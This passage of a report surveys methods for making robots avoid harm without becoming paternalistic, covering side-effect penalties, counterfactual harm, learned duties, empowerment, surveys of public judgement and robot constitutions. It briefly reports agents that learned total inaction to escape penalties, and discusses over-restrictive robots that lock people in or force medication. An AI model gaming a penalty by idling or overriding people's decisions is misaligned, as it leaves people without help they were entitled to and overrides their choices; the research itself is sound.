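A crude version of the stepwise baseline would not penalize a robot for dropping the weight in the example that Susan Calvin describes in "Little Lost Robot". Letting go of the weight does no immediate damage, and a moment later the weight is already falling in the baseline too, so the robot gets no penalty for failing to catch it. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same gap with a robot that puts a vase on a moving belt. Their program therefore projects what would happen with and without the robot's action, assuming the robot does nothing further in either case, and penalizes the difference at once. The robot would receive the penalty for the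 crushed man when it let go of the weight, even if it intended to catch it.

It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means. A robot driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so this baseline wouldn't penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. When a robot is steadying a child's bicycle, doing nothing could mean letting go, in which case the child falls in the baseline and the robot may bruise her arm without penalty. It could also mean holding on, in which case letting go counts as damage.

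*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for another reference point, an agent that hands every decision to a human. The proposal concerns how well an agent performs, not how much it disturbs its surroundings, but a designer could use the same reference point to measure disturbance. In the bicycle example, the baseline would then be whatever the girl's father would have told the robot to do.

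### Paying for action but not for inaction

Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that never moves is never penalized. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this as one reason for using it. But this also means the penalty cannot create a duty to rescue, so that duty has to come from the task reward. Weld and Etzioni's constraints had the same property, since an idle agent satisfied all of them.

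*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising an agent for what it does and never for what it omits, but warns against training on penalties alone. The researchers tried removing the reward for succeeding at the task, and success fell to zero in every run because the agents learned that accomplishing nothing was the safest way to avoid a penalty.

A penalty can discourage useful help, even alongside a reward. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents received requests for favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Feedback about what an earlier favour had broken seemed to work differently, since the agents could keep helping and choose safer ways to do it. A household robot might likewise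 do better to learn that it gripped somebody's arm too hard than to be penalised for gripping it.

The designer also has to set β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed number with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. This improves on guessing, but somebody still has to choose a tolerable rate of violations.

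### Harm compared with a default

Relative reachability treats a lost vase and a lost finger alike unless the designer adds weights. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, looked instead at how well off a person ends up. Their definition puts overall harm into mathematics, by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome of some *default action*:

*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))*

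Here *a* is what the robot did, *ā* is the default action, *x* is the circumstances and *y* is the outcome. *U* measures how good things are by the person's own preferences. The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default might have produced, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. If the person would have been better off under the default, the shortfall counts as harm. Otherwise the harm is zero, and any gain counts separately as a benefit.

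In their medical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30% | 40% |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

Doctors prefer treatment 1, which harms nobody. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment. A robot that considered only survival would be indifferent between the two.

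To make a robot share that preference, the designer subtracts λ times the harm from the value of each outcome. The robot will then depart from the default only if the expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the expected harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found a dose that cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent.

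Their investment assistant example is closer to the grandfather's case. Alice has put 80 dollars into the stock market. An assistant built to avoid all risk will shrink or even cancel her investment, and will never choose a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars. It counts market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant built to avoid only *causing* harm never lowers her expected return. A robot that follows the minimising reading behaves like the first assistant when it bolts the door, because it counts a slip on the ice as heavily as a push.

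The formula makes the robot more reluctant to bolt the door. Suppose again that a lost walk is a harm of 10 to the grandfather, that a broken hip is a harm of 500, and that he has a 3 per cent chance of breaking it. If the default is to leave him alone, bolting the door does him an expected harm of 9.7, because he would usually have come home safely. The expected benefit is 14.7. A robot with λ = 0 bolts the door, but a robot with λ = 1 does so only if the expected benefit exceeds 19.4, so it leaves the door open. The formula stops protecting his walk once the risk passes about 4 per cent, when the second robot bolts the door too.

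### What if the robot only allows the harm?

Richens and colleagues ask whether to "allow" harm, in Asimov's wording, means to cause it by inaction or merely to fail to benefit someone. They answer that it depends on the default. Suppose a patient dies after being left untreated. If a passing stranger with no duty of care chose not to treat the patient, the natural default is not treating, so by the formula the stranger has done no harm. If a doctor made that choice against clinical guidelines, the natural default is the treatment in the guidelines, so the doctor has done harm.

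This fits ordinary judgement and the law on carers fairly well. It also means the formula contains an inaction clause only if someone puts one into the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the formula's user, just as a medical researcher has to choose what to compare a new drug with.

The choice of default alone can decide the outcome. Suppose a cautious manufacturer makes keeping the grandfather indoors the default. Opening the door then needs justifying, and with λ = 1 the robot opens it only if his risk of a broken hip is below about 1 per cent. With the other default, the robot left the door open at risks up to about 4 per cent. Between those two figures, the robot does whatever the manufacturer made the default, even though its forecast and values are the same in both cases.

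Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms somebody if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. In their main example, a self-driving car is heading towards a stationary car. The crash is eight seconds away, but the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury. If the only alternative was to carry on and crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that he would have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right, alerting him was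 also an alternative, and the harm was strict. The disagreement is over which alternatives the car had, and the definition doesn't settle that.

A rule against strict harm would permit the vaccination if the girl would otherwise have caught the disease, because the needle would then harm her without strictly harming her.

For harm that a robot merely allows, the default level serves much the same purpose as the default action. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter in the United States can reasonably expect a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him, whereas in much of Europe the customer only fails to benefit him. A designer could set the girl's default level at an ordinary childhood, which includes some grazes. The robot would then harm her by letting her fall downstairs but not by letting her fall on gravel.

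Each team has criticised the other. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm according to the formula, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should use "no treatment" as the default.

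They answer with the example of an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, yet under the rival definition the officer harmed him, because its test of causation allows us to imagine a rescue while assuming that the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot. This is a serious defect when the definition is applied to a robot that arrives at an accident where nobody could have helped.

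Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem with counting how many people an act leaves worse off. They imagined three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and ranked the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, a sixth of patients die (1) and the rest stay as they are (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop a highly resistant infection (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
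- With weak antibiotics, five sixths develop a less resistant infection (3) and a sixth recover fully (6).

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who started with no treatment and switched each time to the option that seemed to harm fewer people would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients do better on no treatment than on those. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, and Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing averages instead.

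The formula with λ avoids this cycle if the default stays fixed, because it gives each option a single score based on how much worse off it leaves people. But a robot that checked at each step only whether more people would be worse off could reach a bad plan through a series of changes that each seemed reasonable.

### Rules from experts' verdicts

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson collected cases in which ethicists agreed about the right action, rather than trying to define harm. They then had a program find a rule that fitted the cases.

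Their first system, MedEthEx (2006), dealt with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment that would help and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option has a value from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) for each of three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The program subtracts one option's values from the other's, duty by duty, and searches for conditions on the differences that select the ethicists' answer in every training case.

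Under the learned rule, the worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm or seriously violate the duty to do good. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

Suppose the grandfather refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection. The worker accepts his decision, even though he may die, if he refuses because of a religious belief he has held all his life. But if a neighbour has frightened him with a false story about the drug, the worker challenges the refusal, though only by talking to him again. This is close to soft paternalism.

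EthEl, the system that followed, applied the method to a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. An overseer such as a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the dose would do, and how quickly the harm would occur or the good be lost. The duty values change as the hours pass, so the robot accepts a refusal at first, then reminds the patient again or notifies the overseer once waiting would let the patient come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. It might do so within hours for a missed heart drug but never for a missed vitamin pill. The Andersons explained in Scientific American that they had put a principle of this kind into a working robot.

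Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, extended the approach to a care robot with seven duties. These are some of the values at a moment when the robot has promised a reminder:

| Action | Honour commitments | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | +1 | 0 |

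The robot gives the reminder. Notifying somebody else violates autonomy twice as much as a warning does, which fits Sorell's view that telling others about a competent adult's decision needs special justification. The robot's full list of actions also includes recharging itself and engaging with the patient, but not holding anyone's arm or locking a door. This list is therefore the firmest limit on the robot, and no combination of duty values can override it.

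The method has the advantage that people can read the rule and object to it. But somebody has to tell the program whether a decision is fully autonomous, and a prejudiced assessor would turn a permissive rule into a restrictive one. The short scale is also crude, since a value of −2 may have to cover both a week in hospital and a death.

The Andersons' method also needs cases on which ethicists agree, so it suits refusals of treatment better than children's falls. The clinical adviser never got beyond a prototype, but the reminder problem now arises in people's homes. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, can keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

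### Keeping a person's options open

The last approach doesn't use the idea of harm either. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that a robot can't easily interpret a word like "harm", but can estimate how much a person is able to do. They used *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence someone's possible actions have on what they will later perceive:

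*empowerment = max I(A ; S)*

*A* is the person's actions over the next few steps, *S* is what they sense afterwards, and *I* is the information, in bits, that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If each action reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. Someone who can reach eight places has 3 bits of empowerment, someone who can reach two has 1 bit, and someone who is unconscious or dead has none.

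The robot chooses actions that keep the person's empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser that can't hurt the robot blocks a person's way, and the robot does best by standing in the beam so that the person can get past. Blocking the beam doesn't help when the person is too far away to use the gap. The robot also avoids standing right beside the person, because it would be in the way. It does all this without specific rules about lasers or crowding people.

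This gives freedom much more weight than a sum of harms does. Suppose the grandfather can reach eight places with the front door open, two with it bolted, and none if he has fallen on the ice. If the robot expects him to take the path and he has a 3 per cent chance of falling, leaving the door open gives him an average of 2.91 bits, compared with 1 bit if the robot bolts it. On these figures, the robot would leave the door open until the chance of a fall reached two thirds.

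That may be too permissive, since empowerment doesn't account for pain. It also depends on how far ahead the robot looks, which Salge and Polani call a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might catch somebody falling into a pit, but it would miss the benefit of anything that restricts people now and helps them later. If it looks six months ahead, a broken hip removes far more options than one morning behind a bolted door, so the robot has a stronger case for keeping him in.

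### Choosing to have fewer choices

Salge and Polani observe that an agent maximising its own empowerment would prefer to have the option of jumping off a cliff, but wouldn't jump. A robot maximising somebody else's empowerment would be an odd guardian. It would open the door so that the grandfather could take the cliff path, but it would have no reason to encourage him to take it. If the ice threatened his later options, it would have a reason to steer him away.

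People often give up options on purpose. The grandfather might give his car to his daughter, donate his savings to a lifeboat charity or move into a smaller house. Each choice leaves him able to do less, and the formula does not distinguish options he gives up from options he loses. A robot that maximised his empowerment would therefore have a reason to stop him, for example by hiding the car keys.

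A designer could have the robot avoid only the reductions it causes itself. The grandfather could then give away his car, but the robot would no longer have a reason to stop him from falling into a pit, which is the baseline problem again. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that maximising empowerment would encourage interference, and that comparing empowerment with a baseline would miss some losses, because one option can replace another without changing the total. If the robot closed the cliff path and opened one through the allotments, the grandfather would have as many walks as before, but not the one he wanted.

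*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) helps explain why. It draws on a result that links empowerment to how well an agent can expect to do if rewards are spread evenly over all the situations it might aim for. Assuming an even spread is sensible for a stranger but poor for a man who has taken the same walk most mornings for forty years.

The assumption causes less trouble where a person's next decision really is open. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment to train a writing and coding assistant that doesn't try to guess the user's goal. The assistant fills in predictable text, such as routine code, and stops where the user has a real choice to make. A robot could likewise help the grandfather into his boots and then wait to see which way he turns.

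### The needle, the graze and the walk

The four approaches give different answers in the house. The table assumes a do-nothing baseline for the side-effect penalty.

| Approach | Vaccination | Graze | Frosty walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalty | Gives the injection if somebody asks | Lets her fall | Leaves the door alone |
| Counterfactual harm | Gives it, unless λ is very high | Depends on the default and the forecast | Depends on the default, except at very low or high risk |
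| Learned duties | Tries again if she refuses | Has no rule for this | Accepts his decision |
| Empowerment | Gives it if the robot looks far enough ahead | Catches her, unless it looks far enough ahead | Opens the door, but may steer him off the ice |

A robot that is too averse to causing harm would refuse to vaccinate the girl. Suppose the prick counts as 1 unit of harm, the disease counts as 1,000, and she has a 2 per cent chance of catching it without the vaccine. Compared with doing nothing, the injection has an expected benefit of about 20 and an expected harm of about 1, since 98 children in 100 would have stayed healthy anyway and gain nothing from the prick. With λ = 10, the robot gives the injection. With λ = 100, a value that Richens and colleagues also tried in their drug model, it refuses, so a designer who raised λ that far as a precaution would leave children unprotected.

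We can do a similar calculation for the graze, using the invented figures for the apple tree. If the default is to stop the girl, letting her climb has an expected benefit of about 1 and an expected harm of about 0.1, so the robot lets her climb as long as it gives harm less than about ten times the weight of benefit. If the default is to stand back, the robot never stops her. But the benefit depends entirely on the guess that practice prevents one serious fall in a hundred, and a formula can't make that guess more accurate.

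The side-effect penalty is the most permissive about the graze, but a robot under that penalty would let her fall down a well just as readily, unless the designer had separately rewarded it for rescues.

With sensible settings, all four approaches would let the grandfather take his walk on an ordinary frosty morning. They differ when the path is at its worst. Under the harm formula or empowerment, the robot would bolt the door once the chance of a fall was high enough. Under the side-effect penalty, it would leave the door unbolted, but only because the penalty doesn't count dangers the robot didn't create. Under the learned rule, it would accept his decision because the rule treats a fully autonomous refusal as decisive. The program derived that exception from the verdicts of the ethicists who supplied its cases.

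## What do people want a robot to do?

Psychologists have presented members of the public with a dilemma much like the Andersons' and compared how they judge a robot with how they judge a human who does the same thing.

### A nurse ordered to use force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a story set in 2035. A nurse called Lena is looking after a hospital patient in involuntary treatment who refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told her that the patient must take it, but she knows from experience that the drug is not "absolutely indispensable" for the patient's well-being. In half the versions Lena is a 35-year-old woman, and in the other half she is an advanced robot that gets the same information from a database. She either forces the patient to take the drug or disobeys the physician and leaves the patient alone.

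Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7, such as that it was necessary, morally right or inhumane. The paper's summary gives 2,150 participants for the four experiments, but the samples it describes add up to 2,103, and 1,883 remained in the analysis.

| Experiment | People | What else varied | Effect of using force | Extra effect if a robot used it |
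|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 7% | 3% |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 3% | 2% |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 10% | 3% |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 17% | 6% |

The percentages are roughly the share of the differences between people's ratings that each factor explains, once the other factors are set aside.

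In general, people rated the nurse higher for respecting the refusal than for using force. When the nurse used force, they rated the robot nurse lower than the woman, by 0.97 of a point in the first experiment and by 0.56 to 0.70 in the next two. When the nurse respected the refusal, they usually rated the two about the same.

Asimov's laws would give a robot nurse two reasons to use force, because the doctor has ordered it and the inaction clause requires the robot to prevent any harm from the missed drug. Most participants still preferred a robot that refused to use force. Support was highest for the robot that disobeyed an AI doctor.

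But the story makes it easy to respect the refusal, because the patient can apparently manage without the drug. The second experiment suggests that this matters: when the story described Lena, the human nurse, as making constant mistakes, people preferred her to obey the doctor and use force, by about a third of a point. Her opinion is the only reason to think the drug unnecessary, and there is little reason to trust a bad nurse's opinion. So some of the support for respecting the refusal may be agreement that the patient doesn't need the drug. Describing the robot as incompetent didn't produce the same reversal, perhaps because its opinion came from a medical database.

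None of the experiments tested a refusal that would kill the patient. In the third experiment, the patient sometimes died the next day of a sudden illness, though nothing in the story linked the death to the drug. People still rated the nurse lower after a death, whichever decision she had made. A manufacturer could expect a similar reaction if its robot let the grandfather out for his walk and he died on the path, even from a heart attack unrelated to the ice.

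### Insisting without force

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) removes the use of force from the story. Lena, again either a woman or a robot, cares for a patient at home who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and who refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. Each of the 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, read one of the eight resulting versions.

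| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Respects the refusal | Insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Ratings of warmth differed by far the most. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness differed only slightly, and those of trustworthiness differed only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine. The acceptability score also partly overlaps with warmth, because the sixteen statements used to measure it included "Lena is sympathetic" and "Lena is nice".

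Insisting still scored above the midpoint of the acceptability scale, so people preferred a robot that gave way but didn't strongly condemn one that insisted. A family could easily approve of the robot that gave way in a survey and then buy the one that insisted because it seemed more competent, especially if the daughter was choosing rather than the grandfather.

In contrast to the Finnish results, people found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the woman's, even when it insisted, most likely because this robot only talks. People may accept a machine that argues with a patient but not one that holds the patient down, although the two studies also differed in their patients, countries and recruitment methods. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a study by Vanderelst and Willems that fits this explanation. People generally objected to a care robot overriding a patient's wishes, but their ratings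 depended on whether the robot repeated its request or gave the medicine by force, and on whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly poor eyesight.

### Robots that stand by

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues have studied cases in which a robot that does nothing lets people die. In their usual story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. A repairman, or a repair robot, can switch it to a side track, where it would kill one miner who can't hear it coming.

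Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, reported three studies in which people blamed a human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, then tested whether the pattern held in Japan as well as the United States. Their second experiment used a more gruesome version, in which the only way to stop the train is to open a chute that drops a load of coal, and a worker, onto the track. These are the average blame scores from 1,134 people in the two countries:

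| Decision | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chute, killing one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Does nothing, letting four die | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was clear in Japan but too small to be statistically significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, in which people again blamed robots and humans differently only for inaction.

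However, participants still blamed the robot much more for opening the chute than for doing nothing, the opposite of what Malle and Scheutz had found. The finding that people excuse a robot's inaction less readily than a human's is therefore more reliable than the claim that they want robots to sacrifice one person for four. About 56 per cent of the Americans and 45 per cent of the Japanese thought opening the chute was permissible.

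The participants treated doing harm as worse than allowing it, which the First Law does not, but the gap was narrower for the robot. This roughly fits Woollard's view that a robot has no life of its own to excuse it from helping, but the people around it keep their protection against injury.

The scores leave out everyone who said that a robot can't deserve blame, for example because it only follows its program. These people made up 25 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Japanese who read about the robot.

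People may also blame robots for recommending inaction. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed a robot that advised somebody not to act more than a human who gave the same advice, with average scores of 5.3 and 3.4. When the advice was to act, the robot scored 4.2 and the human 3.3, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on. People blamed robot advisers more overall, so the experiment couldn't establish that advising inaction widened the gap.

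Another study, *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found no special standard for machines. In its stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, people gave more blame to whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Those stories contrasted breaking a norm with following one. In the mine scenario, each choice breaks a norm, so people have more room to make excuses for one agent and not for the other.

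### A refusal and a runaway train

The nurse experiments suggest that people don't want a robot to intervene when a patient has refused help. The mine experiments suggest that people blame a robot for not intervening, but the four miners presumably want to be saved, so the two results are compatible. The worker whom the rescue would kill is the only person in the mine who would object to it, and many participants objected on his behalf.

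Two of the cases in the house differ in the same way. When the pan of oil slides towards the girl and her grandfather, both want the robot to stop it, and people would probably blame a robot that stood by. But when the grandfather sets off for the cliff path, he has told the robot to let him go. The inaction clause applies equally to both cases, though the public would apparently judge them differently.

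Both patterns may have another explanation. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put themselves in the repairman's place, and understand why he couldn't bring himself to kill somebody, than to do the same with a robot. Readers may likewise understand why the nurse uses force when a doctor is pressing her to, and judge her less harshly than a robot. This would mean that people make fewer allowances for a robot whether it does too much or too little.

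Research described in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a paper on how a robot's appearance affects moral judgements, gives this idea some support. In the scenario, two drunk people cause an accident at sea, and a rescuer can save either both of them or one innocent victim. People disapproved of a rescue robot that saved the drunk pair, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. This also counts against the minimising reading as a summary of what people want, since a robot that saved as many people as possible would save the pair.

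An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying what the people in danger want. Suppose a dying man has asked a robot not to revive him, and it doesn't. If his refusal matters most, people should blame the robot little for letting him die. If people excuse robots less readily than humans, they should still blame it more than a nurse who did the same.

Many people might prefer the robot not to decide at all. In nine studies, Bigman and Gray (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*) found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. In the nurse's story and the mine, nobody can hand the decision to someone else. A robot in a house often can, for example by asking the daughter to talk to her father before he leaves, but it can't do this when the oil is already moving.

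### Residents, carers and staff

Most people in these experiments were judging something that would happen to somebody else. Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed people closer to the problem: 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine care homes in southern Finland. An interviewer read them the story in which the robot gives the medicine by force.

The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many residents were so concerned about this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked whether a human nurse would have been better, some thought she would be worse, because she would know what she was doing to the patient. Others said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons, or that the nurse could go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant.

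A designer could partly meet this second group's objection. A robot that explained why the doctor wanted the patient to take the drug, and could put the patient through to the doctor, would be less like the "cold machine" they feared. It wouldn't satisfy the 83-year-old woman who thought the robot shouldn't have forced the medicine "because it wasn't necessary". She objected to the force, but her answer doesn't show whether she would still have objected if the patient had needed the drug to survive.

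Heather Draper and Tom Sorell organised a larger international study, published in 2017. They held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 123 older people, family carers and professional carers. The groups discussed stories in which an older person and somebody else disagreed about how to use a robot. Participants tended to prioritise the older person's autonomy, except in some cases where safety was at stake. They favoured persuasion and compromise over letting either side win, and liked the idea of settling some of these questions before the robot entered the home.

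An agreement of that kind suits the grandfather well. He and his daughter could decide in advance whether the robot may mention the ice once or several times, and whether it may ring her if he is late back. The agreement would work less well for a danger neither had thought of.

People's views also depend on their role. In the 2025 study of values in elder care, only the residents didn't want the robot to try to motivate someone who refused. Staff have a professional reason not to simply accept a refusal. Soares and colleagues cite research in a nursing home, where nurses' and doctors' understanding of autonomy varied with the circumstances. The researchers warned that readily accepting a patient's wishes could be negligent if it damaged the patient's health.

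Staff may put safety first because they have seen more broken hips than most people, and that experience deserves some weight. But they may also have to answer for a fall, whereas nobody is likely to discipline them if a resident misses a walk. A manufacturer that consulted only staff would therefore tend to build a more restrictive robot than residents want. Staff might feel obliged to overrule a robot if the manufacturer had consulted only residents.

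### From a story to a house

Written stories give participants facts that a real robot would have to find out. Participants knew that the drug wasn't essential, that the patient at home had no cognitive problems, and that four miners would certainly die. At the front door, much of the disagreement is about facts like these. The daughter may think her father has become confused, while he thinks he is perfectly well. Working out which of them is right is the hardest part of the problem, and a survey that includes the answer removes it.

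Laakasuo and colleagues also point out that participants, who each read only one version, might have answered differently if they had compared the nurse's two options directly. Every choice in the mine experiments leads to a death, so they can't show how people would react to a robot that ignored an easy rescue, such as pulling a toddler from a paddling pool. They provide even less evidence about whether a robot should let a child graze a knee.

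The samples also have weaknesses. Soares and colleagues recruited people through social networks and acquaintances, and removed 317 of the 841 who started, mostly for skipping more than half of the questions. Two thirds of those who remained were women, and only about one in nine had ever needed care themselves. In the comparison of Japan with the United States, the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so age may explain some of the differences between the countries.

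Participants also pictured the robot differently. When Soares and colleagues showed people six pictures and asked which was closest to the robot in the story, about a quarter chose the most human-looking one and another quarter chose the next most human-looking. The rest had pictured something more mechanical. People who had imagined a more human-looking robot rated its conduct slightly more acceptable, so a real robot's appearance might change their answers. Months of living with the robot might change them more, because people who dislike the idea of a robot at the bedside may come to trust it, while others who like the idea at first may get tired of its warnings.

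Even a perfect survey couldn't settle what a robot ought to do, because people's approval can depend on things that should make no difference. In an additional experiment with 403 Finnish students, Laakasuo and colleagues described the human nurse as either popular or unpopular with her coworkers. The unpopular nurse was sometimes late and unwilling to work overtime, which should have no bearing on a patient's right to refuse a drug, yet the students preferred that she medicate the patient by force.

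Surveys can help a designer predict which robots people will accept and which rules will cause outrage, but they are a poor guide to how much protection each person should have. The care-home residents who needed the most help objected a little less to the forced medication, and a few "supposed they would get used to anything". A designer who relied on approval would give the weakest protection to people who had already lost the most control over their lives.

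## What do today's robot rules and AI models do?

Sermanet and colleagues recall how roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle, so a designer can now write a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, and give it to the AI model that controls the robot. The exact wording of the inaction clause therefore matters more than it did for Winfield's robots, which used numerical scores.

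### The clause that AutoRT left out

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early robot constitution. Google DeepMind used it for a fleet of one-armed robots that collected training data in four office buildings over seven months. A language model received a description of what each robot could see, proposed tasks such as picking up a sponge, and then checked the proposals against the constitution. The first rule was "A robot may not injure a human being". The researchers had deleted the inaction clause, as the authorities do in "Little Lost Robot", but they gave a different reason. Their robots had limited agency, and they did "not want to bias towards in-action".

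The second half of that reason is puzzling. The clause forbids a robot to stand by, so deleting it ought to make standing by more likely. Perhaps the researchers feared that a model that took the clause literally would reject every task, since a robot picking up a sponge isn't watching the stairs. But a robot with no tasks is also failing to watch the stairs, so the clause doesn't favour idleness. The worry makes sense only as a guess about how a language model would react to the wording. Running the same robots with and without the clause would test that guess.

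The first half of the reason is better. The robots succeeded in 4.7 per cent of attempts when acting on their own with a learned control program, 21 per cent with a simple scripted program for picking things up, and 82 per cent when a person steered them remotely. The constitution also barred them from lifting anything heavier than a book and from attempting any task involving humans or animals. If the clause had stayed in, one rule would have required a robot to help a choking man and another would have forbidden it to touch him. The duty to prevent harm lay with people instead. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless they were working behind a barrier, and each robot had a physical stop button.

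This justification holds only while the robots are weak. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that by July 2026, DeepMind had a model that could make a humanoid robot walk, crouch and tie knots. Anyone who copied AutoRT's first rule into such a robot would need a new reason for leaving out the inaction clause.

Ahn and colleagues also swapped Asimov's other two laws, so that a robot protected itself before it obeyed orders. They thought their robots needed protection from people who might ask for dangerous tasks. Asimov's robot must enter a burning room to save someone, and swapping the laws alone would not change that. If only the inaction clause were deleted, a person could still order the robot in. With both changes, the robot must refuse the order if the fire would destroy it.

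### Duties to warn and report

A year later, DeepMind's researchers had AI models write the rules. Sermanet and colleagues describe a process that began with an ordinary picture of a home or office. A model suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another program merged thousands of these rules into constitutions.

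One constitution of 64 rules restores part of the inaction clause. It requires the robot to activate emergency systems or seek help if a situation becomes unsafe, to report hazards to the appropriate authorities, and to remind people about safety when appropriate. These duties are much narrower than Asimov's because a robot can fulfil them by speaking or sounding an alarm, without having to grab anyone.

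The same constitution tells the robot to obtain consent before performing any action. Taken literally, this would make it ask the falling girl's permission before catching her. But *SciFi-Benchmark* explains that the merging program sorts the rules by importance, and in this constitution human safety comes first and consent seventeenth. That ranking works well for the girl but much less well for the grandfather, because it gives the robot a reason to bolt the door. The duty to report hazards could also lead the robot to tell others about his walk without his consent.

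These limited duties made little difference to the scores on the first ASIMOV benchmark, DeepMind's collection of safety questions for robots. Answers based on the 64 rules matched people's judgements 84.0 per cent of the time, slightly less often than answers based on Asimov's three laws. The two sets of rules did equally well on a harder test in which the model had to treat good as bad. The best constitution scored 87.7 per cent, and 80.9 per cent on the harder test, but it was almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel.

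The benchmark was a poor test of a duty to step in, because most questions gave the model an instruction and asked whether that instruction was undesirable. A few instructions involved leaving something undone. In one, a robot cook leaves the kitchen with the stove on, and in another, a school caretaker walks away from a freshly mopped floor without putting up a sign. But the cook and the caretaker are responsible for those dangers, like the workman who leaves a manhole open. A rule against abandoning a danger one has created would cover both cases without a general duty to rescue.

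### What companies, standards and laws require

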